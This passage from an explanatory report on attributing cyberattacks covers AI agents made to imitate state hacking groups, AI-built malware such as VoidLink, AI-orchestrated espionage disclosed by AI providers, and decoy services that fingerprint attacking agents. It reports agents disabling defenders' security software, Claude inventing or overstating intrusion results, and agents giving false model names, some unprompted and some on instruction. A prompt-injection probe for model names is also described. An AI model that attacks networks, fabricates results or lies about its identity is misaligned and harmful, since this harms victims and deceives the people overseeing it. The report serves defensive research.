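The limit set by the report will probably last longer. A model that has only a description of a tool must write its own code to do the same job and guess any value the report marks as unknown. Investigators who have the original malware can check both against it, much as Kaspersky's researchers compared Olympic Destroyer's code with NotPetya's.

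Some of the evidence in the report comes from outside the malware. Earth Alux sent data stolen from different victims to the same cloud storage account, which an imitator who has only read the report does not control. The report also mentions two tools that other groups probably use, so even a perfect copy of them would do little to direct suspicion at Earth Alux.

### Grading evidence that a model can copy

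Flores and colleagues concluded that copying confuses attribution only for analysts with a "primitive view" of it, meaning those who rely solely on TTPs or indicators. They recommended the Diamond Model, which also considers servers and victims, and advised grouping attacks by the attackers' intentions, objectives and targets. *Vibe malware*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, concluded that the method would appeal less to beginners than to groups that want to mislead investigators. That fits the result, because a state-backed group already has programmers who can finish the code.

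The same company tries to guard against such tricks with a system for grading evidence. According to Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework*, its analysts give each type of evidence a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for how credibly it points to the attacker. A single internet address gets D4, which is weak. Consistent targeting of one sector gets B2, and a custom malware loader gets A2, the highest of the published examples. The analysts do not adjust these scores during an investigation, but gain confidence by combining evidence from different parts of the Diamond Model and trying to rule out rival explanations. Hilt assumes attackers will plant false flags and mimic one another.

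The Earth Alux experiment casts some doubt on the A2 grade. Hilt justifies the grade by saying that custom tools take effort to develop and often last from one campaign to the next, but a model reduces that effort. The high grade still makes sense for a loader whose code matches samples that only investigators and the original group have. It makes less sense for one that merely behaves as a public report describes. The published example does not distinguish between these cases, though the company may do so in practice, since Hilt presents only an outline of a larger internal system.

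### How much detail should security reports publish?

If attackers can use a report as instructions, security companies have a reason to publish less. Flores and colleagues considered this argument and rejected it. They acknowledged that attackers read such reports, which members of the Conti ransomware gang mentioned several times in leaked discussions. But they argued that reports help defenders far more than attackers, because defenders learn what to look for and companies can build protection around it. For example, Splunk, which sells software for searching security logs, published an *Analytics Story* for its customers that names several Earth Alux tools and describes their behaviour.

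They think publishers should keep publishing but consider how a model could misuse a description and test this before release. They did not measure the benefits or the harms. Their conclusion also suits their employer, which uses its research to sell security products and gains attention from its reports, though that does not make it wrong. In their argument about defenders, they did not spell out that malware that behaves as a report describes may set off the alarms that defenders built from that report. A forger who copies that behavior therefore runs a higher risk of discovery during the attack, even if he wants investigators to find the tool afterwards.

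Detection and attribution also require different details. A defender wants to stop a backdoor no matter who is using it, while an investigator needs to know whether the user is its usual owner. Companies could publish what defenders need and withhold a few features that matter only for attribution, much as police withhold details of a crime to test confessions. But outsiders could not then check the attribution, and they might doubt it, as experts at first doubted the American account of the Sony attack.

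Withholding details in future would not remove what is already public. The 2026 experiment used the group profiles in MITRE ATT&CK, which draw on years of reports.

### Five groups, one model

In the subtitle of *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) announced "the collapse of TTP-based attribution". APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a common term for a skilled and often state-backed group. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, in a harness (the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and control loop). They assigned it five identities: Sofacy (listed as APT28), Sandworm (APT44), Lazarus, the Chinese group APT41, and APT29, which they identify with Russia's foreign intelligence service.

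For each group, they wrote a few pages of instructions based on its ATT&CK entry, covering its history, aims and typical techniques. Within each test network, the rest of the attacker's task was the same for all five groups, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from the written profile or from chance.

One test network imitated a technology company and had about 20 computers. The other imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency in a military exercise, and had about 15 computers with barriers between its parts. Each attacking agent faced a defending agent that had a 30-minute head start. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or a much smaller model made by Alias Robotics. There were 20 runs of about six hours each, one for each combination of five groups, two networks and two defenders.

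The attackers took control of between two and 12 computers in each of the ten enterprise runs. In the military network, the researchers counted nine successful defences and one draw, although in one of the nine the attacker took control of two computers after the defender's session had ended. The assigned group did not affect who won.

After each run, the researchers had the same language model read the logs and label the actions with ATT&CK techniques, and a human supervisor checked the labels. The team then compared the techniques with the official profile of the group the agent was imitating, including techniques associated with software the group has used.

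In all 20 runs, the agents began by scanning, looking for available services and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten enterprise runs, they also took over the defenders' security software, a step that none of the five profiles described. Balassone and colleagues found differences between the groups only after the agents had broken in.

No agent gained entry through phishing, wrote custom malware, encrypted its communications with a control server or removed its traces, all of which real groups do. An agent imitating APT29 sent phishing emails in the military network but got no response. The networks had no real staff to deceive, which partly explains the gap between the agents and real groups. The lack of staff explains less about the missing malware or the traces left behind, which did not depend on anyone opening an email.

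The agents sometimes behaved very differently from the groups described in their instructions. The APT29 instructions described quiet operations lasting months or years, but the agent had less than six hours and guessed passwords so noisily that defenders noticed after 35 minutes in one enterprise run and two hours in the other. The Sandworm instructions described the group as the most destructive state-backed group in history and mentioned the false clues in Olympic Destroyer. The Sandworm agents wiped no disks, and the paper reports no planted clues, but their task was to spread through the network, which gave them little reason to do either.

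### Precision and recall

Balassone and colleagues measured the imitation with precision, the share of an agent's techniques that appear in the chosen group's profile. A second measure, recall, is the share of the group's profile that the agent used:

precision = techniques used that are in the profile ÷ all techniques used

recall = techniques used that are in the profile ÷ all techniques in the profile

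Suppose an agent uses ten techniques, and eight of them are among the 60 in a group's profile. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 13%. Most of what the agent did matches the group's known behavior, but it used only a small share of the group's known techniques.

In the enterprise network, precision ranged from 55% to 80%:

| Group imitated | Techniques observed | Found in that group's profile | Precision |
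|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| Sofacy (APT28) | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| Sandworm (APT44) | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

Precision alone is a poor measure of imitation when an agent uses only common techniques. An agent that just scanned a network and guessed passwords could score 100% for any group whose profile includes both. Longer profiles also make matches more likely, and counting the techniques of every tool a group has used lengthens the profiles.

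Recall was much lower. The researchers put it at 4% to 34% of the techniques that the test networks allowed, and at 4% to 8% in the military network, where agents seldom got past the first steps. In their appendix, which combines all four runs for each group, the agents covered roughly half of the listed techniques.

Low recall alone does not show that an intrusion is an imitation. An ATT&CK profile covers what a group has done over many years and against many victims, so a genuine intrusion will also match only part of it. The researchers did not compare the agents with single, genuine intrusions by the same groups, so it is unclear whether a recall of 34% is unusually low.

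The missing techniques are more informative. The appendix lists about 30 ways of evading defences and hiding traces across the five groups, and the agents used only two or three of them. They used none of the listed techniques for destroying data or wiping disks, which appear in the profiles of Sandworm and Lazarus. An investigator with the whole record might notice that a supposed Sandworm attack included a lot of password theft but none of the techniques Sandworm is famous for.

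### How well each run matched the other groups

A precision of 55% for Lazarus would be evidence of Lazarus only if the same actions matched other groups less well. Balassone and colleagues did not report how each run scored against the other four profiles, and they tested only five of the groups in a catalogue that now holds 178. Their appendix allows a rough check, because it lists the relevant techniques for each group and marks the ones the agents used.

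About a dozen of the techniques that counted as successful imitation appear in all five groups' lists. The appendix marks about 26 techniques in the Lazarus list as used. Of these, 21 are also listed for APT29, 20 for Sofacy, 20 for APT41 and 18 for Sandworm. This count favours Lazarus because it includes only techniques in the Lazarus list. The paper also names at least three techniques that the agents imitating Lazarus used but that are missing from the Lazarus list, and every other group's list has at least one of them. With those three included, the agents' techniques match about 26 in the Lazarus list and 23 each in the APT29 and APT41 lists.

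The difference is only three techniques, and the Lazarus agents also used several techniques outside the Lazarus profile that the paper doesn't name. If enough of those belong to APT29 or APT41, the imitation would resemble that group more than Lazarus. An investigator who simply chose the closest profile could then blame a group that was neither the attacker nor the one the forger meant to imitate.

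The behaviour that the paper treats as specific to each group has the same problem. The paper gives one late-stage technique each for Sofacy, APT29 and APT41, all ways of stealing or reusing login details. Each technique also appeared in a run assigned to a different group. The technique presented as typical of Sofacy, for instance, appeared in runs for APT41, Sandworm and Lazarus.

The ATT&CK profiles of hacking groups overlapped even before anyone gave them to a language model. *Kitten or Panda?* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2026) found that only 34% of groups in the catalogue had a technique that no other group in it used. Software was more distinctive, and 73% of ATT&CK groups had a program of their own, but that share fell to 24% in Malpedia's broader collection. The researchers then combined the two sources and added the software flaws that groups exploit and further techniques from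 published reports, but 64% of groups still had nothing unique. The paper urges caution in using such profiles for attribution.

Ransomware investigators face a similar difficulty when a victim wants to know whether the gang demanding payment is under sanctions. For *High Stakes, Low Certainty*, van der Horst, Kho and colleagues interviewed 20 experts and analysed incident reports. They found that high-level indicators, which practitioners consider more reliable than items such as server addresses, were not specific enough for accurate attribution.

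Combinations of techniques may be more revealing than single ones. *To Change Or To Stick* (2024) looked for techniques that occur together in a group's activity more often than chance would predict. It found 590 such associations across the groups it studied and counted 445 (75%) as unique, with very little overlap between groups. The associations that groups shared mostly concerned stealth and exploring a victim's internal network. Some associations may look unique only because few campaigns have been recorded. Even so, two groups with the same list of techniques may combine them in different ways.

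Balassone and colleagues compared lists of techniques, but not combinations of techniques or the procedures used to carry them out. Two attackers who guess passwords get the same ATT&CK label even if one uses a common public tool and the other wrote its own. The study therefore tested the least detailed form of the behavioural evidence that investigators use.

### Does attribution collapse?

Balassone and colleagues make two claims that are hard to reconcile. In the abstract, they write that the agents reproduced the groups well enough to be "plausibly mistaken for the real groups". In the discussion, they write that the agents' traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles" and that the imitation is too generic to tell one group from another. They argue that the findings are compatible, because agents may reproduce a group's habits late in an attack while behaving alike at the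 start.

That explanation would work if the late stages clearly separated the groups, but the overlap in the appendix suggests they did not. The evidence supports the second claim better. The agents did things many groups do and left out much of what sets each one apart.

The researchers would have needed a blind test to support the claim about mistaken identity. They could have given analysts a mix of genuine intrusions and the agents' runs without naming the suspected group, allowed "unknown" as an answer, and measured how often the analysts named the intended group. The paper doesn't describe concealing the assigned identity from the model that labelled the actions or from the supervisor who checked its work, so expectations may have influenced which techniques they recorded.

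An agent without a profile would have been another useful comparison. The same team had earlier run such agents in both test networks, but it does not report how closely their actions matched those of the five groups. If an ordinary agent matched Lazarus at 50%, for example, the instructions would account for only five of the 55 percentage points. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how much of the match came from imitation rather than Opus 4.6's normal behaviour.

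The agents also behaved alike in large part because of the experimental design. All the attackers used the same model, harness and tools, and within each network they faced the same weaknesses. Human intruders might also choose the same easy way in. The researchers list the single model and harness among the study's limitations. They repeated part of the work in a separately developed harness and got similar precision for Sofacy and APT29. However, two of the paper's co-authors developed that harness, and the researchers did not test the other three groups in it.

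Commercial interests are another reason to want independent replication. Seven of the 11 authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops the attacking harness and one of the defending models, and another works for the company that supplied the test networks. A finding that its agents can operate like state-backed groups is good publicity for Alias Robotics. The paper nevertheless declares no competing interests. It does report less flattering results, including the agents' failure to break through the military network and the long list of behaviours they missed.

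The experiment also left out most of the evidence investigators use. The researchers provided the machine the agents worked from and chose the victims, so the runs contained no evidence from rented servers, a group's own malware or its choice of targets. The paper can show at most that matching techniques to public profiles is unreliable, which Saha and colleagues had already shown for human attackers.

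If the second claim is right, such agents are better at hiding than at imitation. An analyst who sees only common techniques has little reason to blame Lazarus in particular. Under the system Hilt describes, she could track the activity under a temporary label until she had evidence from other parts of the Diamond Model.

Common techniques can still do harm when investigators already suspect a group. If every group is about equally likely to use them, their likelihood ratio is close to 1, and they barely change the investigator's earlier estimate. An attack on a ministry that Russia is known to want to spy on would still look Russian, mostly because of the choice of victim, and nothing in the agent's behaviour would clear APT29. A careless analyst could then cite an 80% match as confirmation.

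## Real attacks made with AI, and how they were attributed

As of early December 2026, no government, security company or AI provider appears to have publicly confirmed a cyberattack in which the attackers used a language model to frame someone else. But attackers routinely use models, and investigators have published detailed accounts of several cases.

In these cases, AI can mislead investigators about an attacker in three ways. It can make the attacker look like another group. It can make the attacker hard to tell apart from others, because machine-written code and common tools show few of the attacker's personal habits. It can also make one person look like a large organisation. Only the first of these can produce a false flag.

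### The search for a confirmed case

The clearest false flag reported in 2026 involved no known use of AI. *Muddying the Tracks* (2026), from the security company Rapid7, describes an intrusion that looked at first like the work of Chaos, a criminal gang that rents its ransomware to others. The intruders emailed ransom demands, and the stolen data later appeared on the gang's website, but they never encrypted any files. Their malware carried a digital signature that researchers had already connected to MuddyWater, a group affiliated with Iran's intelligence ministry, and it contacted a server linked to the same group. Rapid7 attributed the attack to MuddyWater with moderate confidence. A language model could have written the emails, but because the data appeared on the gang's real site, the intruders may also have had an arrangement with Chaos, which a model could not have supplied.

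Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a propaganda operation rather than a cyberattack. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic had Claude, Anthropic's model, write scripts and posts that appeared to come from a local radio station. The user also forged documents from the country's gendarmerie and defence ministry, though Anthropic did not specify whether Claude helped. Investigators who track the Russian mercenary company Wagner tipped off Anthropic and independently confirmed who was involved.

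The lack of a confirmed AI-assisted false flag is weak evidence that nobody has tried one. To confirm a case, investigators must expose the deception and discover that a model helped with it. Suppose they expose half of all such operations and can show the use of a model in a fifth of those, so that they confirm one in ten. If attackers had carried out five operations, there would be a 59% chance that investigators had confirmed none of them, compared with about 4% if attackers had carried out 30. On these invented figures, the public record fits a handful of attempts much better than dozens.

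### VoidLink: one developer who looked like three teams

In January 2026 the security company Check Point published its findings on VoidLink, a set of malicious tools for Linux computers, especially cloud servers. According to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), the researchers were struck by how mature it was. Some components hid deep inside the operating system, others explored cloud services, and VoidLink kept improving as the researchers watched. They took it for a large project by an advanced attacker. According to Cybersecurity Help's *VoidLink malware likely built by a single developer using AI*, the first assessment pointed to highly skilled Chinese-speaking developers.

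The developer then accidentally left a folder open on a server, where the researchers found source code, test reports and planning documents in Chinese. The documents divided the work among three teams, each with its own programming language, and set out a schedule of more than 30 weeks. At first, this seemed to confirm the impression of a well-funded organisation.

The dates did not fit such an organisation. The earliest plan was dated 27 November 2025, and by 4 December, according to a test report, VoidLink already worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. The folder also held files that TRAE SOLO, an AI coding assistant, had created automatically and that preserved parts of the developer's instructions. The researchers concluded that a model had written the plan and then most of the code, probably under the direction of one person. The code matched the plan's style rules so closely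 that they had little doubt its author had followed them.

File dates are easy to forge, but someone had also uploaded a working copy of VoidLink to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, by about 4 December. The developer did not control VirusTotal's record of that upload, so it is better evidence of the malware's age than the file dates. The start date still depends on the developer's own files.

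Check Point also had a model rebuild the malware from the planning documents, and the result resembled VoidLink's source code in structure and content. This shows that the plan could have produced the malware, but not how many people were involved, because such detailed instructions would lead to similar code whoever gave them. The estimate of a single developer is based mainly on the speed of the work and on evidence that a model invented the three teams.

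There is no sign that the developer meant to deceive anyone. Splitting a large job among imaginary teams is a way of organising a model's work, and he presumably did not expect outsiders to read the documents. VoidLink therefore looked like the work of a larger group, but not of any known group.

The leaked files corrected the estimate of the project's size, but Check Point still did not name a person, group or state. The Chinese documents suggest a Chinese speaker, although a model can write Chinese for anyone. Security Boulevard's *VoidLink Represents the Future of AI-Developed Malware* (2026) reported that nobody had used VoidLink in an attack, so investigators also had no victims to consider.

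Because AI helped build the malware in this case, its quality was a poor guide to the resources behind it. But the AI assistant also left dated and unusually thorough records that a human programmer might never have written. The researchers saw those records only because of the open folder, and without it their first impression would probably have stood. They asked how many other AI-built tools had left no such traces. In a later survey of AI-related threats, Check Point Research (2026) reported that the most capable users of AI leave far fewer traces in criminal forums than beginners do.

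### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during a spell of snow and cold, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams, compares the attacks to arson. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. At the plant, security software stopped the attackers' data-wiping malware. After more than three further months of investigation, CERT Polska reported that the attacks had also affected a second heat and power plant.

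Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, blamed groups directly linked to the Russian services for the data-wiping attack on Poland's energy systems, according to Help Net Security's *Poland repels data-wiping malware attack on energy systems*. Investigators also pointed to Russia but disagreed about which group was responsible. CERT Polska named the cluster Static Tundra, which analysts link to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and gave no confidence level. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security companies ESET and Dragos instead attributed the attack with moderate confidence to Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence unit that American prosecutors blamed for Olympic Destroyer.

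CERT Polska based its attribution mainly on the hijacked servers and Cisco routers that the attackers had worked through. Commercial records of internet traffic led the investigators to more hijacked devices with almost identical characteristics. The way these devices communicated largely matched what Cisco and the FBI had published about Static Tundra, a group also known for its interest in energy companies and industrial equipment. An imitator could have read the same publications, but would also have had to take over a similar network of devices and run it in the same way. However, nobody had publicly linked Static Tundra to a destructive attack before, which counted against the attribution.

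The link to Sandworm rested more on the malware and the group's history. The wiper used at the plant, which ESET named DynoWiper, behaved somewhat like wipers that Sandworm had used, and the attackers launched it with a technique known from Sandworm's tools. ESET also noted that the attack came ten years after Sandworm's attack on the Ukrainian power grid in December 2015. Anyone could choose such a date or copy a published technique. CERT Polska found the similarities between the wipers too general to count DynoWiper among Sandworm's tools, and found no shared source code in the launching script. It could not determine whether Sandworm had taken any part.

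The attack on the manufacturing company used a different wiper, a script that CERT Polska called LazyWiper. The part of the script that overwrites files differed from the rest in structure, style and indentation, and contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written this part. In its chapter on attribution, it went further and judged that a model had probably written most of the script. It added that LazyWiper had no distinctive features, so it could not be used in attribution.

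This is a rare official statement that machine-written code deprived investigators of a clue to who the attackers were, but it is hard to tell how much of this was due to AI. If a model wrote only the part that overwrites files, the rest might still have shown the habits of the person who wrote it. CERT Polska also found few distinguishing features in the script the attackers used to spread the wipers, and it did not suggest that a model had written that script. Short scripts may reveal little about their authors, whether people or models write them.

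The loss also did little damage to the investigation. The attackers had spread LazyWiper through the company's network in the same way and on the same day as DynoWiper at the plant, and CERT Polska concluded that one attacker was responsible for everything. AI also does not explain the disagreement over whether that attacker was Static Tundra or Sandworm. That dispute was about how to weigh the evidence from the servers against the evidence from DynoWiper, and CERT Polska did not judge any of DynoWiper's code to be machine-written.

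### Anthropic's disclosure of November 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that several accounts were using Claude to break into organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

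A victim sees only the intrusion against it, while an AI provider can see what its customers asked the model to do, when, and against whom, so it can connect attacks on organisations that have no contact with one another. Anthropic's records showed thousands of requests at the busiest times, at a rate of several operations per second, too fast for a person to have directed each step. They also showed at which points people had stepped in. Other evidence suggested that the operators had passed their access to other teams after the first break-ins.

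This view mattered more because the attackers relied overwhelmingly on freely available hacking tools and used very little malware of their own. To a victim, they would not have resembled any particular group, much as the agents imitating five different groups behaved alike in the *Synthetic APTs* experiment.

Anthropic acknowledged two limits of its account records. They showed only what happened on Claude, and Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work. A recorded claim of a successful break-in therefore does not prove that one occurred, and Anthropic had to check the intrusions separately.

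An AI company can also know what an account did without knowing whom its user worked for. Payment details, internet addresses, language and working hours can all help identify the employer, but a careful customer can falsify most of them. Anthropic's report calls the group Chinese and state-sponsored without giving reasons, and it contains no server addresses, file fingerprints or account details that outsiders could compare with their own data.

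Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else did. Since then, AI agents have carried out long intrusions with little supervision in both experiments and real attacks, which weakens Tentler's objection. Beaumont's complaint is still valid, and the public attribution to China rests on Anthropic's word. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold details, such as keeping the group from learning how it was caught, and it did share information with the authorities. It also had a commercial interest in the story, which it used to argue that Claude was crucial for defence.

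Using AI weakened the evidence available to each victim, but it also gave the AI provider evidence that would not have existed if the attackers had worked by hand. The provider's evidence helps attribution only if the provider looks for such activity and others have reason to trust its conclusions.

Anthropic's September 2026 report described a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic found the campaign consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, another name for the Russian group APT29. It gave more support for its claims this time, publishing indicators and some of its reasons, including the operator's use of Russian, an online handle and the choice of targets.

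In another case, Anthropic identified individuals behind an espionage operation. The group were Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, who had examined foreign government networks and searched for unknown flaws in security products. Two of them were undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Identifying them did not settle whether a state was behind the operation, and Anthropic did not name a government sponsor. The group collected foreign military material that matched the interests of state intelligence, but it concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China.

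### Accounts that belong to someone else

Provider records can also point to the wrong person. Companies that build a model into their own software connect to it with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer to bill. Anthropic found that criminals were stealing these keys in large numbers. The thieves could resell the keys or use the computing power for free, and their activity appeared under the key owner's name, which helped hide their identity.

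In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. He ran the campaign for a month using only stolen keys, and his traffic blended with their owners' traffic. He went after 42 targets and broke into at least 14. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

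In the records, these attackers looked like the account owners. They do not seem to have chosen the owners in order to frame them, so the misleading trail was a by-product, as it probably was when Turla used Iranian tools. Anthropic still distinguished the thieves from the owners, but an investigator who relied on the account name alone would have suspected a victim.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a Chinese-linked group that had targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia and used software that pools many accounts across several AI providers. Such software can mask individual users' patterns of activity, and no single provider sees everything a group does. Google's analysts think providers can still detect this activity by studying the servers that relay the requests. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave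 no provider records.

### State and criminal use in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks attackers through its own investigations and through their use of Google's model, Gemini. In February 2026 it had not yet seen state-backed groups gain capabilities from AI that fundamentally changed the threat. By May it was describing attackers' use of AI as industrial in scale. A North Korean group, APT45, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. The Chinese group APT27 had used Gemini to speed up work on an application that probably managed a network of relay devices, which hides where an attack comes from.

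The analysts also reported the first attack code for a previously unknown flaw that they believed criminals had developed with AI. The criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, and Google's discovery may have prevented that. The analysts were highly confident that a model had been involved because the code had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score, though they did not think the model was Gemini. These features did not show which criminals had used the model.

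CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malware programs used against Ukrainian organisations, contained large amounts of useless AI-written code meant to make them look harmless. LONGSTREAM, for example, checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. Google's analysts still linked both programs to suspected Russian groups, which shows that AI-written code does not by itself prevent attribution.

By September, Google was warning that AI gave attackers with few resources the reach of a state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). The same month, Anthropic wrote that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that for decades investigators had treated sophisticated operations as a mark of states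 and crude ones as a mark of amateurs or petty criminals.

Reports disagree about how much an attacker's own skill still matters. Cisco Talos found that it made a large difference, with novices achieving limited results and experts building complex tools. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that dangerous users now differ from the rest in how they organise the AI's work rather than in technical skill. The two findings may partly reflect different measures, since organising a model's work well is itself a skill. According to Check Point, VoidLink's developer combined deep security knowledge with a disciplined way of directing the model. Polished malware may therefore still suggest a capable person, but it is much weaker evidence of a team or a budget.

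Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of state-backed operations and 1% of all others reach a certain level of sophistication. An investigator who starts with even odds that a state was involved would be about 98% sure of it after seeing that level. If AI raises the 1% to 10%, she would be only 80% sure. If criminals and lone hackers far outnumber state groups, she would need to start from much lower odds, and the same evidence might then leave a state less likely than not.

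## What defenders can still identify when a model does the work

Code written by a model may show few of the habits of the person who requested it, but it does show patterns from the model, such as the nonsensical comments in the LazyWiper script. Investigators can therefore try to identify the model and harness an attacker used. Knowing this would not identify the attacker, but it could help investigators link attacks and work out which AI provider might hold records.

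### Which model wrote the code

Code stylometry works on language models as well as on people. Samples are easier to collect from models, because a model will write as many programs as researchers request.

In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) had eight models write a C program for each of 4,000 tasks, producing 32,000 programs in all. They trained a classifier on 80% of the programs and tested it on the rest. When choosing among five models from different companies, the classifier was right 95.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It also told GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o, two closely related OpenAI models, 97.6% of the time.

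This was not guaranteed, because models learn from overlapping collections of public code and can copy one another's styles. But the figures may overstate how well the method works. The 4,000 tasks were variations on 300 templates, so the classifier probably trained on programs that solved nearly the same problems as those in the test. An investigator would seldom have samples so similar to the code under investigation.

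Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, tested the same idea on JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. All five researchers had worked on the C study, so this is not an independent confirmation. They had 20 models write ten programs for each of 250 tasks. Their classifier picked the right model 95.8% of the time among five candidates, 94.6% among ten and 88.5% among 20.

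People often compress or disguise JavaScript before they release it, so the researchers also tested altered versions. Accuracy was 91% after they removed comments and spacing, and 93% after they shortened the names in the code. When they scrambled the programs with one tool and partly restored them with another, accuracy was 85%, or about 80% with 20 candidates. Programs left scrambled were harder to identify, which the researchers attributed to their much greater length.

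Tihanyi's team compared pairs of programs to see what the classifier might be detecting. They scored how similarly values moved through the two programs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs written by the same model averaged 0.40, and pairs written by different models averaged 0.19. The gap was about as wide for short sequences of words and symbols (0.25 and 0.04), but simple edits destroy those sequences. Part of a model's signature therefore seems to lie in the logic of its programs.

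Real attacks would be harder to trace to a model. In both studies, one model wrote each program from start to finish, and the correct model was always among the candidates. Attackers may combine code from people and several models, as the maker of LazyWiper may have done. Neither study reported results for compiled malware, although malicious scripts usually arrive as readable text. Tihanyi and colleagues warned that fingerprints can change quickly as companies release new models, and that models may write more alike if they train on one another's output.

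### Decoy services for attacking agents

An agent that attacks a network also sends requests, types commands and fills in forms, and defenders can record all of this on their own machines. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that lead agents to reveal more. The title refers to a biblical story in which people's pronunciation of one word revealed where they came from.

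The decoys look like ordinary company systems and offer passwords or keys as bait. To get them, the agent must supply information that such a system might plausibly require: the name of the model it runs on, given when it connects to the service, and short texts, such as a note explaining a planned change. The researchers then compare short sequences of characters in these texts with samples from known models. They call a model's characteristic way of writing its "accent".

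Researchers tested 15 models, most of them in three popular harnesses, on seven kinds of task that ranged from finding weaknesses to stealing data. On the two decoys that collected both a name and written text, a classifier identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs, compared with about 7% for random guessing. The result held when the agent used a harness or pursued a type of goal that was not in the classifier's training data.

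Most of this accuracy came from agents giving their names. Names alone identified the right model in 88% of runs on one decoy and 90% on the other. Although nobody had told the agents to lie, 32% of runs across three decoys included at least one false name, usually that of a retired model. Thirteen of the 15 models claimed at least once to be the same old version of Claude. The researchers suggested that such names are common in training data, or that some models had learned from the output of others. They listed the common false names and took the first plausible name that was not on the list. This was right in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name an agent gave.

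The writing was weaker evidence. Using the writing without the names, the classifier identified the right model in 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on the other. That is far better than chance, but an investigator who relied on the writing alone would be wrong about half the time. When the classifier could offer three candidates, the right model was among them in 67% and 78% of runs, respectively.

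The researchers compared the decoy with prompt injection, which means placing instructions to an AI system in material it will read. The decoy obtained the agent's true name in 14 of 15 runs, while planted instructions that asked for it directly obtained it in none of 30. Every agent whose reactions they analysed identified the instructions as attempted manipulation, and many concluded that the server was a trap.

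Another decoy identified the harness from its behaviour, without requesting anything. Harnesses differ in whether they hide passwords before showing text to the model, how long they wait for a slow command, and whether they run several actions at once. The researchers worked out rules from the source code of about 20 harnesses and tested them on Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code. The rules identified the right harness in 92% of runs, compared with 25% for guessing among the four. Claude Opus 5 ran only in Claude Code, so the result for that harness may partly reflect the model's behaviour.

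These results suggest another way to interpret the *Synthetic APTs* experiment, in which the attacking agents shared one model and one harness and behaved much alike. That similarity would confuse an analyst looking for signs of Lazarus or Sandworm, but it might help identify the software used in the attacks.

Until now, investigators have mostly learned about an attacker's software through the attacker's mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign in which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the model DeepSeek and the harness Hermes Agent from logs the attacker accidentally exposed, much as the developer of VoidLink had left a folder open. The researchers also recorded real attacks on a few decoys they put on the internet. One came from an agent they identified as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. They had tested neither the model nor the harness,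 and their classifier can recognise only models it has samples of, so they presumably learned the model's name from the agent itself.

Decoys work only on attackers who touch them. In another team's test described in the paper, an attacking agent recognised 97% of a set of publicly available decoys with a list of clues to look for and 19% without it. Pasquini's team expects any decoy to lose its value as attackers learn about it, so they had Claude Opus 5 design and revise their decoys and hope to keep replacing old ones this way.

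### Agents that give a false name

An attacker can tell an agent to lie about which model it runs on. Pasquini's team tested this on one decoy with six of the models, instructing the agents to give a particular false name whenever asked. The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs, so the share of runs in which the declared name identified the right model fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method's accuracy fell just as far, because it accepted any plausible name.

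The instruction hardly changed how the agents wrote. The classifier that used only their writing was right in 81% of runs without the instruction and 77% with it. The researchers then changed the combined method so that it accepted a declared name only if they had writing samples from that model, and otherwise relied on the writing. This raised its accuracy on the lying agents from 8% to 79% and did not lower its accuracy on the truthful ones.

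The recovery may be less complete in practice. In the main experiment, the right model was identified from its writing in only 54% of runs on the same decoy. The result in the false-name test may be higher because that test covered a narrower range of models and tasks. The researchers tried only three false names, all belonging to models outside their set of 15, so the 79% may not apply to other false names. The agents were also told to hide their own names, but they were not asked to write like another model.

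### From a model to a culprit

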